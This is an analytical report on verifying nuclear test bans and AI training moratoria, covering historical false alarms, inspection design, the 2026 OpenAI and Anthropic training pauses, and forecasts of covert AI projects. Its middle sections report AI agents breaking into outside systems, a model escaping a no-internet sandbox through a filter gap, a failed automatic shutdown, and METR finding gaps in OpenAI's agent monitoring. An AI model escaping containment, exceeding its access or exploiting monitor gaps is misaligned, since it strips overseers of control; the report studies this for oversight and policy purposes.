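On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near the Russian nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. Two days after the tremor, the CIA told senior American officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear device. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and on 27 August the accusation became public.

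The analysts had some grounds for suspicion. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reports that satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground at the site, with cables leading to nearby buildings, just as before earlier tests. But within an hour of the tremor, computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia had placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 60 miles from the island. The CIA's committee threw out data from two stations as poorly calibrated, and decided that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Someone then garbled this conclusion, and the alert placed the tremor at the test site without qualification and listed the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

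Better data settled the question. Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, used records from a station in northern Finland that was not part of the treaty's network. Earthquakes produce stronger shear waves, relative to compression waves, than explosions do, and this tremor had the pattern of an earthquake. Shear waves also travel more slowly than compression waves, falling about one second behind every ten kilometres. They lagged eight seconds more than in a past nuclear test, so the tremor was about 80 kilometres farther from the station than the test site. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* confirmed the location with records from a second station.

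In a statement on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA (1997) accepted that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear, but still would not say whether it was an earthquake. The activity at the test site was real, and Russia described it as experiments without nuclear fission, which the treaty allows. The United States had conducted similar experiments in Nevada that summer and had rejected a proposal to let foreign observers watch.

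Russia demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL, but the episode did more damage to the treaty. Richards and Kim thought it showed how well monitoring worked, since it implied that seismologists could detect an unmuffled explosion of 0.05 kilotons at the site. Critics cited it to argue that nobody could verify the treaty, and the US Senate rejected the treaty two years later, partly because of doubts about verification.

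### The Vela flash

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite detected a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, all from nuclear tests. Suspicion fell on Israel, perhaps with South African help. Both countries had joined the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests.

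A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the flash detected by a U.S. Vela satellite in 1979 was probably not a nuclear explosion. Brightness readings from the satellite's two light sensors had differed in a way they had not during earlier nuclear tests. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and the Naval Research Laboratory reported underwater sounds consistent with an explosion. Aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. In 2018 two researchers argued that traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep supported the theory that the flash was a nuclear test.

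No government has publicly settled the matter. Unlike the seismologists in 1997, investigators had no second set of clear records, and there was no site to visit. Either the flash was a test and the violator escaped any penalty, or it was a meteoroid and two countries have been under suspicion for 47 years because of a faulty reading.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ni

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that spy satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain, and that analysts suspected a secret reactor. The site was later identified as Kumchang-ni (also written Kumchang-ri). NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* dates the first suspicious photographs to 1989. The tunnels looked large enough for a reactor, dams and pipes at the site could have been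 part of a cooling system, and the construction crew had also built North Korea's main nuclear centre.

Quinones (1998), a former American diplomat who had travelled widely in North Korea, made the case for an innocent explanation in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. Quinones had found that tunnelling was normal there. The army had put factories and bases underground because it remembered American bombing in the Korean War. Other tunnels led to gold mines, and one huge excavation was for a hall to display gifts to the country's leader. Quinones suspected that officials had leaked the story to change American policy, and called for a visit to the site.

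North Korea first demanded $300 million for access. In March 1999 it accepted a visit alongside an American project to improve its potato harvest, while the United States kept sending large amounts of food aid and denied that this was payment. Paying for inspections is risky because it gives a poor country a reason to start excavations that look suspicious.

The agreement specified what the visitors could measure, film and photograph. Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May. According to the US State Department's *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni* (1999), they found unfinished tunnels, mostly bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. FAS's *Kumchangni* adds that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, though major changes could have made them usable. A second visit a year later found the site unchanged.

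The visitors did not get inside the site until nine months after the newspaper story. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* notes that the suspicion almost ended American funding for the 1994 agreement in the meantime. Some doubt remained even after the visit, because satellites had detected extra vehicles and people at the site beforehand, and the visitors never established what the tunnels were for. The visit also could not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in the country. In 2010 North Korea showed an American scientist a uranium enrichment plant that it had built at another site.

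### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, which might have worked as the spinning parts of uranium centrifuges. On 10 April the CIA wrote that the tubes had little other use. The next day the Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, judged that Iraq more likely wanted them for conventional weapons. By May it had found that Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket from tubes of the same alloy, diameter and thickness, and had owned 160,000 of them in 1989.

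The CIA did not change its view. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the agency claimed that the tubes matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s, although they were over twice as long and their walls were more than three times as thick. In a joint assessment in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies called the purchase compelling evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's analysts dissented about the tubes.

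UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In their first two months, nuclear inspectors from the IAEA carried out 139 inspections at about 106 places, according to UN News (2003). On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme or wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, said his team needed months more. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

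After the war, American search teams found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme in Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. More than 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American troops died in the war and the violence that followed. President Bush had other reasons for invading, but the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that even the Senate committee's Republican chairman acknowledged Congress might not have authorised force if the intelligence had been accurate.

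The British government made similar mistakes. The official review led by Lord Butler, summarised by RFE/RL (2004), criticised a public dossier of September 2002 for omitting intelligence officials' warnings about the limits of their evidence. Butler also thought the dossier should have left out its best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy some of its banned weapons within 45 minutes.

### How the analysts went wrong

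The Senate committee blamed the American errors chiefly on a shared assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to do so again. They argued that Iraq would not have bought innocent goods through front companies. But Iraq also used front companies to buy lawful civilian goods, and sanctions forced it to hide any military purchase, including parts for rockets. Iraq was therefore almost as likely to hide an innocent purchase as a guilty one, so the secrecy should hardly have changed the analysts' minds. Secrecy is similarly weak evidence against companies that smuggle AI chips, since they would hide their purchases whether or not they planned to use the chips for banned training.

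Many reports can also come from one person. The claim that Iraq made germ weapons in lorries rested largely on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on about 100 reports, but American analysts could not question him directly. In 2011 he admitted he had made the story up. According to the Acronym Institute, Butler likewise found that the British had relied too much on Iraqi dissidents.

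Analysts also built conclusions on earlier conclusions without accounting for the doubt in them. They took a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons work. From this they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from that, that it had resumed production and might hold 500 tonnes. If an analyst is 70% sure of each of three such steps, the last is only about 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

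When searches found nothing, analysts took this as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. A failed search cannot raise the probability of a violation, because searchers are at least as likely to find nothing where there is nothing to find. Suppose there is an even chance that a state has a secret programme, and that a search would miss such a programme 60% of the time. After one failed search, the probability should fall to

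0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

After a second independent search, it should fall to about 26%. The CIA instead suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

The effect of pressure from political leaders is harder to judge. The Senate committee and the WMD Commission found no evidence that it had distorted the analysts' conclusions, but three Democratic senators on the committee replied that the analysts had worked under intense pressure. Haste certainly contributed to the error, as the joint assessment went from first draft to approval in eight days without outside review. The CIA also asked contractors to assess the tubes, gave them only its own material and received their report a day later.

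Leaders may also prefer not to find a violation. Critics of the Ruina panel point out that an Israeli test would have been awkward for President Jimmy Carter, who had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt.

### What ended the doubt

Satellite photographs raised the suspicions about Novaya Zemlya and Kumchang-ni, but a different kind of evidence settled each case, seismic records for the first and a visit for the second. Analysts would have learned little from more photographs of the Kumchang-ni tunnels, since they already agreed that someone was digging.

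Neither inspectors nor dissenting experts changed the outcome in Iraq, because the accusers had never said what evidence would satisfy them. At Kumchang-ni, the two sides had agreed beforehand on what the team would examine, and the United States accepted the result. The parties to a moratorium could likewise write down, before any inspection, which findings would clear a site.

### A worked case: 50 MW at a new site

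Suppose two rival states have banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and one notices that a new site in the other's territory has suddenly started drawing 50 MW. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that could power about 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would reach that limit in 58 days, so the inquiry must be faster than the one about Novaya Zemlya.

The checks below are ordered from least to most intrusive, roughly following Wasil and colleagues, who group verification methods by how much access each requires.

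| Check | What it could rule out | What a complying operator could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recheck the meter data and the location | A measurement error, or a load that belongs to a declared site | Nothing needed |
| 2. Search permits, company registers and old satellite images | A factory whose owner, product and power needs are known | Nothing needed |
| 3. Take new satellite images, including thermal ones | A load with too little cooling for 50 MW of chips | Nothing needed |
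| 4. Ask the owner for an explanation | A business whose output matches its electricity use | Hourly power use, building permits and sales totals |
| 5. Walk through the building with an escort | Any use that does not involve large numbers of computers | The machine halls, with screens and documents covered |
| 6. Open randomly chosen machines and read serial numbers | A cluster of AI chips disguised as other computers, or chips missing from the declared stock | Chip types, numbers and proof of purchase |
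| 7. Install power sensors and collect chip readings | Most large training runs from that day on | Readings that contain no customer data or model parameters |
| 8. Check past records and rerun samples of the work | A forbidden run before the inspectors arrived | Fingerprints of its records, and reruns in a sealed facility |

The first check would require few resources, and it might have prevented the false alert about Novaya Zemlya. The next two would identify many ordinary factories, though some industrial sites look very similar to data centres from outside.

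If an owner says a building is a cryptocurrency mine, inspectors can test the claim by opening machines at random, because a typical Bitcoin-mining chip can do only one kind of calculation and cannot train a model. If one machine in 20 were really an AI server, opening 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The owner would not have to reveal trade secrets such as the mine's customers, electricity price or profits.

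If the owner says instead that the site runs AI models for customers, the inspectors need the last two checks. Because the chips keep no trace of past work, the inspectors should ask on the first day for fingerprints of all the site's records, so that they can detect any later changes. The owner may have falsified the records before then, so the reruns and an independent record of power use would matter.

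If the first four checks took three weeks and arranging entry took two more, inspectors would arrive on day 35, with 23 days to spare. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the chips would reach it in six days, and no inquiry of this kind could finish in time. The parties would then have to require owners to declare large computing sites before connecting them to the grid, so that the checks could take place during construction.

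### When inspections serve as espionage

A state could also use weak suspicions as an excuse to look inside its rival's best data centres. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without the UN's knowledge. The reports supported what Iraq had long alleged. The inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

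The United States lost its best source of information as a result. The Senate committee found that American agencies had relied so heavily on the inspectors that, after 1998, they had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on its banned weapons. That gap and the analysts' assumptions led to the mistaken assessment of 2002.

An inspector in an AI data centre could learn how the owner connects its chips, who its customers are and where a saboteur could do the most damage. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects AI chip users to object to inspections for these reasons, but points out that states accepted similar risks in nuclear inspections.

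Rules can limit the abuse of inspections without letting the accused state veto them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The treaty's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and can consider charging the accuser for part of the cost. An AI agreement could add a yearly limit on the visits each state may request and choose inspectors from third countries. Such limits would also protect some violators, particularly if the accuser had used up its visits.

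Protecting owners' secrets during inspections would make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. If 90% of violators and 60% of innocent owners would refuse an unrestricted visit, violators are only 1.5 times as likely to refuse as innocent owners. If safeguards reduced refusals among innocent owners to 10%, and 90% of violators still refused, violators would be 9 times as likely to refuse.

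## What outsiders could check in the company pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training, OpenAI twice and Anthropic once. No law or treaty required them to, and no inspector had a right to visit. Each halt followed incidents in which AI agents got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach. There is no evidence that either company broke its pause, but no outside check on record confirms that either kept it. What the public knows about the pauses comes from the companies.

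### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. It was also worried by early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs went ahead. In another post, *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, all training or its products.

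On 20 September an OpenAI model was working on a search task in an environment that should have had no internet access. It found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported three weeks later. The halt began between the escape and the disclosure, so it lasted 6 to 11 days.

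Anthropic's pause followed three break-ins by its Claude models, which it reported on 30 July, and another incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, states that for several weeks the company had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. An environment is a set of tasks together with the software that runs and grades them. Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

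| Pause | What stopped | How long | When the company announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 6 to 11 days | 25 September |

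The timing of the announcements alone ruled out most outside checks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of OpenAI's first pause to late July, so the two-week pause was over before the public heard of it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the company published its account the day before. Only the September pause was still fully in force when outsiders learned of it.

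### Whether anyone could have broken these promises

None of the three announcements included a limit in FLOP, the names of the data centres involved or the number of chips that would stand idle. Outsiders therefore had no figure to check a measurement against, unlike the critics in Memphis who counted xAI's gas turbines.

The wording of the pauses also left out a lot of training. OpenAI's summer halt applied to models "intended for deployment", which could leave out models built only for research. The model that escaped in September was an internal research model, so the summer halt might not have covered it. The hold on OpenAI's largest planned run was more definite because it concerned a single project. But an outsider who did not know that run's planned size could not have distinguished it from the smaller runs that continued.

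Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk, and outsiders have no list of them. Press coverage made the scope less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused "training of unreleased models", a much broader halt than Anthropic described. A reader who thought Anthropic had promised this broader halt could have mistaken permitted training for a breach.

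The September pause had the clearest scope, but even so, accounts of its terms differed. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's safety preparation, wrote on X that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", according to Kahn. TechSpot reports that the pause stopped only inference with tools. An employee who asked an unreleased model a question without tools would have broken the pause as Carroll described it, but not as TechSpot did.

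OpenAI also decided when its own pause could end. It promised to check that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system to look for others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a company statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders cannot measure a company's confidence. A company that can lawfully end its pause whenever it feels ready also has little reason to cheat, so good behaviour in these cases is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a moratorium they could not end themselves.

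The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, pointed out that neither company was pausing in the sense that campaigners for a halt mean. He still considered the pauses substantial, and thought Anthropic's halt to higher-risk training was probably much more expensive than its halt to testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

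### What power use, releases and staff could show

Power readings would have been of little help. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025 implies a load of about 1.7 gigawatts, at 10 MW per 10,000 chips. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one chip in a hundred had kept training through a two-week pause. At 40% utilisation, the total would be

17,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1.21 million seconds ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP

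That is eight times the MIRI draft's limit for an entire model, yet the chips would have drawn only about 17 MW. A change of 1% would be indistinguishable from normal variation in the load, even if someone had metered every site.

Even a company that kept its promise might not have used less power, since it could give the idle chips other work. OpenAI had plenty of other work for them. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. Serving customers also took computing power, since ChatGPT and the public API kept running during the September pause, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong.

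Model releases were just as uninformative. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it disclosed its pause, but Mowshowitz was fairly sure that the model had finished training well before and had spent the last few weeks being cleared for release. That fits the gaps of two to nine months between training and release described earlier, which are far too long for release dates to reveal a two-week pause.

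Staff statements are somewhat stronger evidence, because people like Carroll are in a position to know. But Carroll was announcing the company's decision, so his post was not an independent source. An engineer who privately told a journalist or evaluator the same thing would have been more convincing, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made such conversations less likely.

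OpenAI's account is somewhat more credible because the company admitted that its automatic shutdown had failed during the September escape, which a firm inventing a flattering story would probably have left out. But Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more careful about safety. They therefore had a reason to announce a pause whether or not it slowed them much.

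Outsiders did have one kind of evidence that did not depend on the companies' word, the traces that agents leave when they reach the internet. Transluce, an independent AI research group, said an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, according to Kahn. This was before OpenAI announced its second pause, so it is not evidence of a breach. A similar trace from a few days later would have been evidence of one if investigators could show that it came from one of the suspended models and not from a customer's agent.

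The lack of such traces proves almost nothing, because a training run that stays inside its environment leaves none. These traces should also become rarer. KSL reports that OpenAI barred internet access for its frontier models when it resumed training in October. This makes the training safer but removes one of the few signs of it that outsiders could see.

### Who had access

Both companies turned to outside evaluators to study the incidents. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic planned an independent review, with METR, of what its models had done. A researcher with deep access to a company's systems might notice a large training run that was supposed to have stopped, but neither company announced that it had asked anyone to look for one. In its August statement, OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external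 organisations as its approach developed.

No American regulator was responsible for checking a pause. A federal scheme from June lets companies show new models to national security agencies before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes how the government's new AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. OpenAI had resumed training by then. President Donald Trump did not want to enforce a slowdown. The day after OpenAI announced its second pause, Condon quoted him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

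### What a company may not see on its own machines

A company can also be wrong about its own computers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, reported several gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents and found that the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI says it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a set capability level use tools.

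This monitoring is designed to detect misbehaviour by agents, not to list training jobs, so the gaps do not mean that OpenAI was unaware of its own runs. But agents write and execute code on the company's research machines, and nobody may know what computing an unmonitored agent starts.

Stopping a run that the company knows about can also take longer than planned. During the September escape, TechSpot reports, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. On 10,000 H100s, two and a half hours of training is about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring a run but below its thresholds for a ban. An ordinary fault could put an honest company in breach of a very strict moratorium.

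Anthropic describes a similar problem with its own rules. It tries hard not to train models on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide their thinking. It still found that faulty settings had caused some runs to train on this reasoning. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

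A company could therefore announce a pause in good faith and still be running forbidden training. A verifier who found the training would have to work out whether it was deliberate. Comparing the company's list of jobs with independent readings from the chips or their power supply would help, because those readings would include work the company had overlooked.

### What the promised auditors could check

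Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The published terms give these auditors no authority to check a pause. The White House describes their job as "to monitor model safety", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the White House accord.

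That accord is "nonbinding", according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

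An auditor who monitors model safety may still find useful evidence, since records of what models did in training also show that training took place. To check a pause, however, the auditor would need a complete list of the company's computing sites, including rented ones, and access to records of the jobs run on them. The company would also have to define the pause in terms those records could contradict, for example by promising not to update the parameters of certain models between two dates.

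*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If developers had to file this documentation with an auditor, the auditor could look for large runs that had none. For now the guidelines are OpenAI's own, and the company calls full safety cases an aspiration.

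Companies can give their auditors these powers by contract, without waiting for a law. The contract should also let the auditor publish more of the evidence than METR could in its October assessment of Anthropic's research.

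## Simulations and forecasts of a secret AI project

No outsider has yet exposed a large secret AI training project, so estimates of how one would fare have to come from models. Two groups published such estimates in 2026. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting team, wrote a story about a Chinese project hidden under a dam and supported it with calculations. MIRI simulated a training run spread over thousands of small sites. Both groups want an international agreement and think cheating on it would be hard, which is a reason to check their assumptions.

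### The project under the dam

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, appeared in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread the development over many years, perhaps a decade. *AI 2040* presents the plan, "Plan A", as a recommendation and its account of the plan's effects as a forecast.

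Under Plan A, governments would declare their large data centres and let each other monitor them, and companies would publish their research as it happened. Some training would continue, and AI would keep improving at a controlled pace. A secret project would therefore be competing with lawful projects that were still advancing, unlike under a complete halt.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo describes the kind of cheating that worried his team most, in which the Chinese government smuggles chips to a site beneath a hydroelectric power station and trains AI there. The team worked out how the chips would arrive, how much power they would need and how fast the research would go. In the story, the site has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. By the earlier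 rule of thumb, that many H100s would draw 500 MW, though newer chips would need less. A dam could supply the power without a grid connection, and the river could carry off the heat, as a river did at Syria's hidden reactor.

The 500,000 figure is a choice made for the story. A supplement, *Covert AI Projects*, estimates with 80% confidence that a state could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal and the United States tracked chips competently. That range comes from a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a post by a member of the team. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

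| Case | Share of the world's computing | H100-equivalents, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| The story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

The project in the story is thus only a third the size of the median. The range also covers what a state could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence", so American analysts might well have ambiguous evidence and be arguing about it.

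Experience with export controls suggests that even the high end of the forecast may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the 20.2 million counted worldwide. A state that hid 3% of the chips in 2029 would have 6 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecast, because the smuggled chips went to many separate buyers over several years of patchy enforcement, and a treaty would require those buyers to declare them. Still, it shows how much the forecast depends on its assumption of "competent US execution".

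The forecast also assumes that the other 98% or 99% of the world's computing is accounted for. Kokotajlo wants research data centres to publish their logs on a public website in real time, because monthly audits would leave a company free to do as it liked between visits. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

### Why the authors expect it to be slow

This project is enormous relative to the thresholds in the moratorium proposals. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would pass 10^27 FLOP, the threshold of the loosest proposed ban, in about 58 days. The paper nevertheless predicts that the project would not overtake the lawful ones, on the view that the speed of AI research depends heavily on the computing available for experiments.

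Their best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the computing would take six times as long to get through an "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. Answering readers, a member of the team said a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, the delay is

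6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

A year of work at a leading company would take the secret project about 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22. This estimate is a rough extension of the paper's rule, but it helps explain a result that puzzled one reader. In the scenario, the companies are about a year from superintelligence when the pause takes full effect in 2030, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044.

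The result depends heavily on the amount of hidden computing. If the thirtyfold gap describes the project in the story, a project of the median size would be only ten times smaller than the leading company and would finish the same work in six years, well before 2040.

The team estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach "top-expert-dominating AI" undetected before 2040. That means AI better than the best human experts, which the lawful projects in the scenario reach in the mid-2030s. The remaining 90% includes every project that stays hidden but is too slow, so it is not the chance of detection. The team also gives about a 50% chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by 2040. They think an open breakdown, like the one that ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, is much more likely than successful cheating.

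Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives a simpler version in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. In his version, inspectors trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. His 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, and a delay that long is more plausible for the smaller projects in that range than for one with 3 million H100-equivalents.

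*Suggestions For Further Work* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing and that the estimates could be much improved. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

### What the critics add

Published research could greatly speed up a secret project. Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, so the project's engineers could read about each advance as soon as anyone else. In a passage quoted in the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and the scenario acknowledges that the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

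One proposed remedy is to steer lawful companies towards improvements that would be hard for a secret project to copy or use. A new model design is easy to copy from a paper, but a huge library of training tasks or software tuned to a particular chip is not. Some methods also work only at a scale that a secret project could not reach. One reader asked what would prevent the project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid.

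The secret project might also steal a lawful model's parameters or distil the model. In the scenario, the countries quickly become confident that they can prevent theft. Without that confidence, they could stay paused, but *Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges that the plan relies on them eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. It also calls for better ways to limit what a violator could gain from distillation.

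Another critic pointed out that the chips would wear out after about five years. That figure is a guess, but the objection is a good one against a project that needs 14 years. If chips fail at random after an average of five years, only about 68,000 of the 500,000 would still work after ten, and the project would have to get every replacement past the inspectors. Better methods could make up for the losses. In this example, the remaining chips would still achieve more each year as long as the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of at least 1.22 a year, and the recent factor has been about three. Ageing would therefore cripple the project only if the agreement also slowed research drastically.

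The same critic put spies' chance of discovering a secret project at more than 70%, though in a world that had gone further than Plan A and dismantled its chip factories. The critic named no period, but if it is ten years, the yearly chance is about 11%. That is close to the rate for secret weapons programmes, since about half of the five cases described earlier came to light within about six years. At that rate, other countries would have an 80% chance of discovering a project that lasted 14 years, but only a 50% chance if it lasted six. The true rate is probably lower, because the record includes only programmes that someone eventually found. However, a secret AI project might be easier to discover, because none of those weapons programmes had to divert hundreds of thousands of products from a handful of suppliers.

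This critic also doubted that anyone would try a secret project, since governments willing to sign such a deal would themselves fear AI. Other readers replied that each country would still gain power from an AI stronger than the treaty allowed. A government that feared AI more would ask for a lower limit and then be just as tempted to exceed it.

Even good evidence may not lead to action. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the evidence that somebody is building dangerous AI would come from a panel of experts who disagree. Under Plan A, the final penalty is to destroy the other side's newer data centres and lose one's own in return, so a president would have strong reasons to believe the least alarmed expert. Another critic noticed that in Plan A's list of ways it could fail,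 the monitoring usually works and leaders explain the warning away. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his greatest worry was regulators approving something dangerous. The 10% estimate concerns only whether a project stays undetected, so it excludes the risk that leaders ignore a project that analysts have detected.

### MIRI's simulation of scattered training

The AI Futures Project imagined one very large site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) instead considers a violator that divides its chips among many sites, each too small to need registration.

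The first version of MIRI's draft treaty required registration for any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one group if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or were working on a task together. MIRI set the link threshold below the speeds AI developers normally use but above those of almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

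Distributed training was therefore already illegal, but the ban was hard to enforce. One small group of chips would look lawful to an inspector who found it, and the owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

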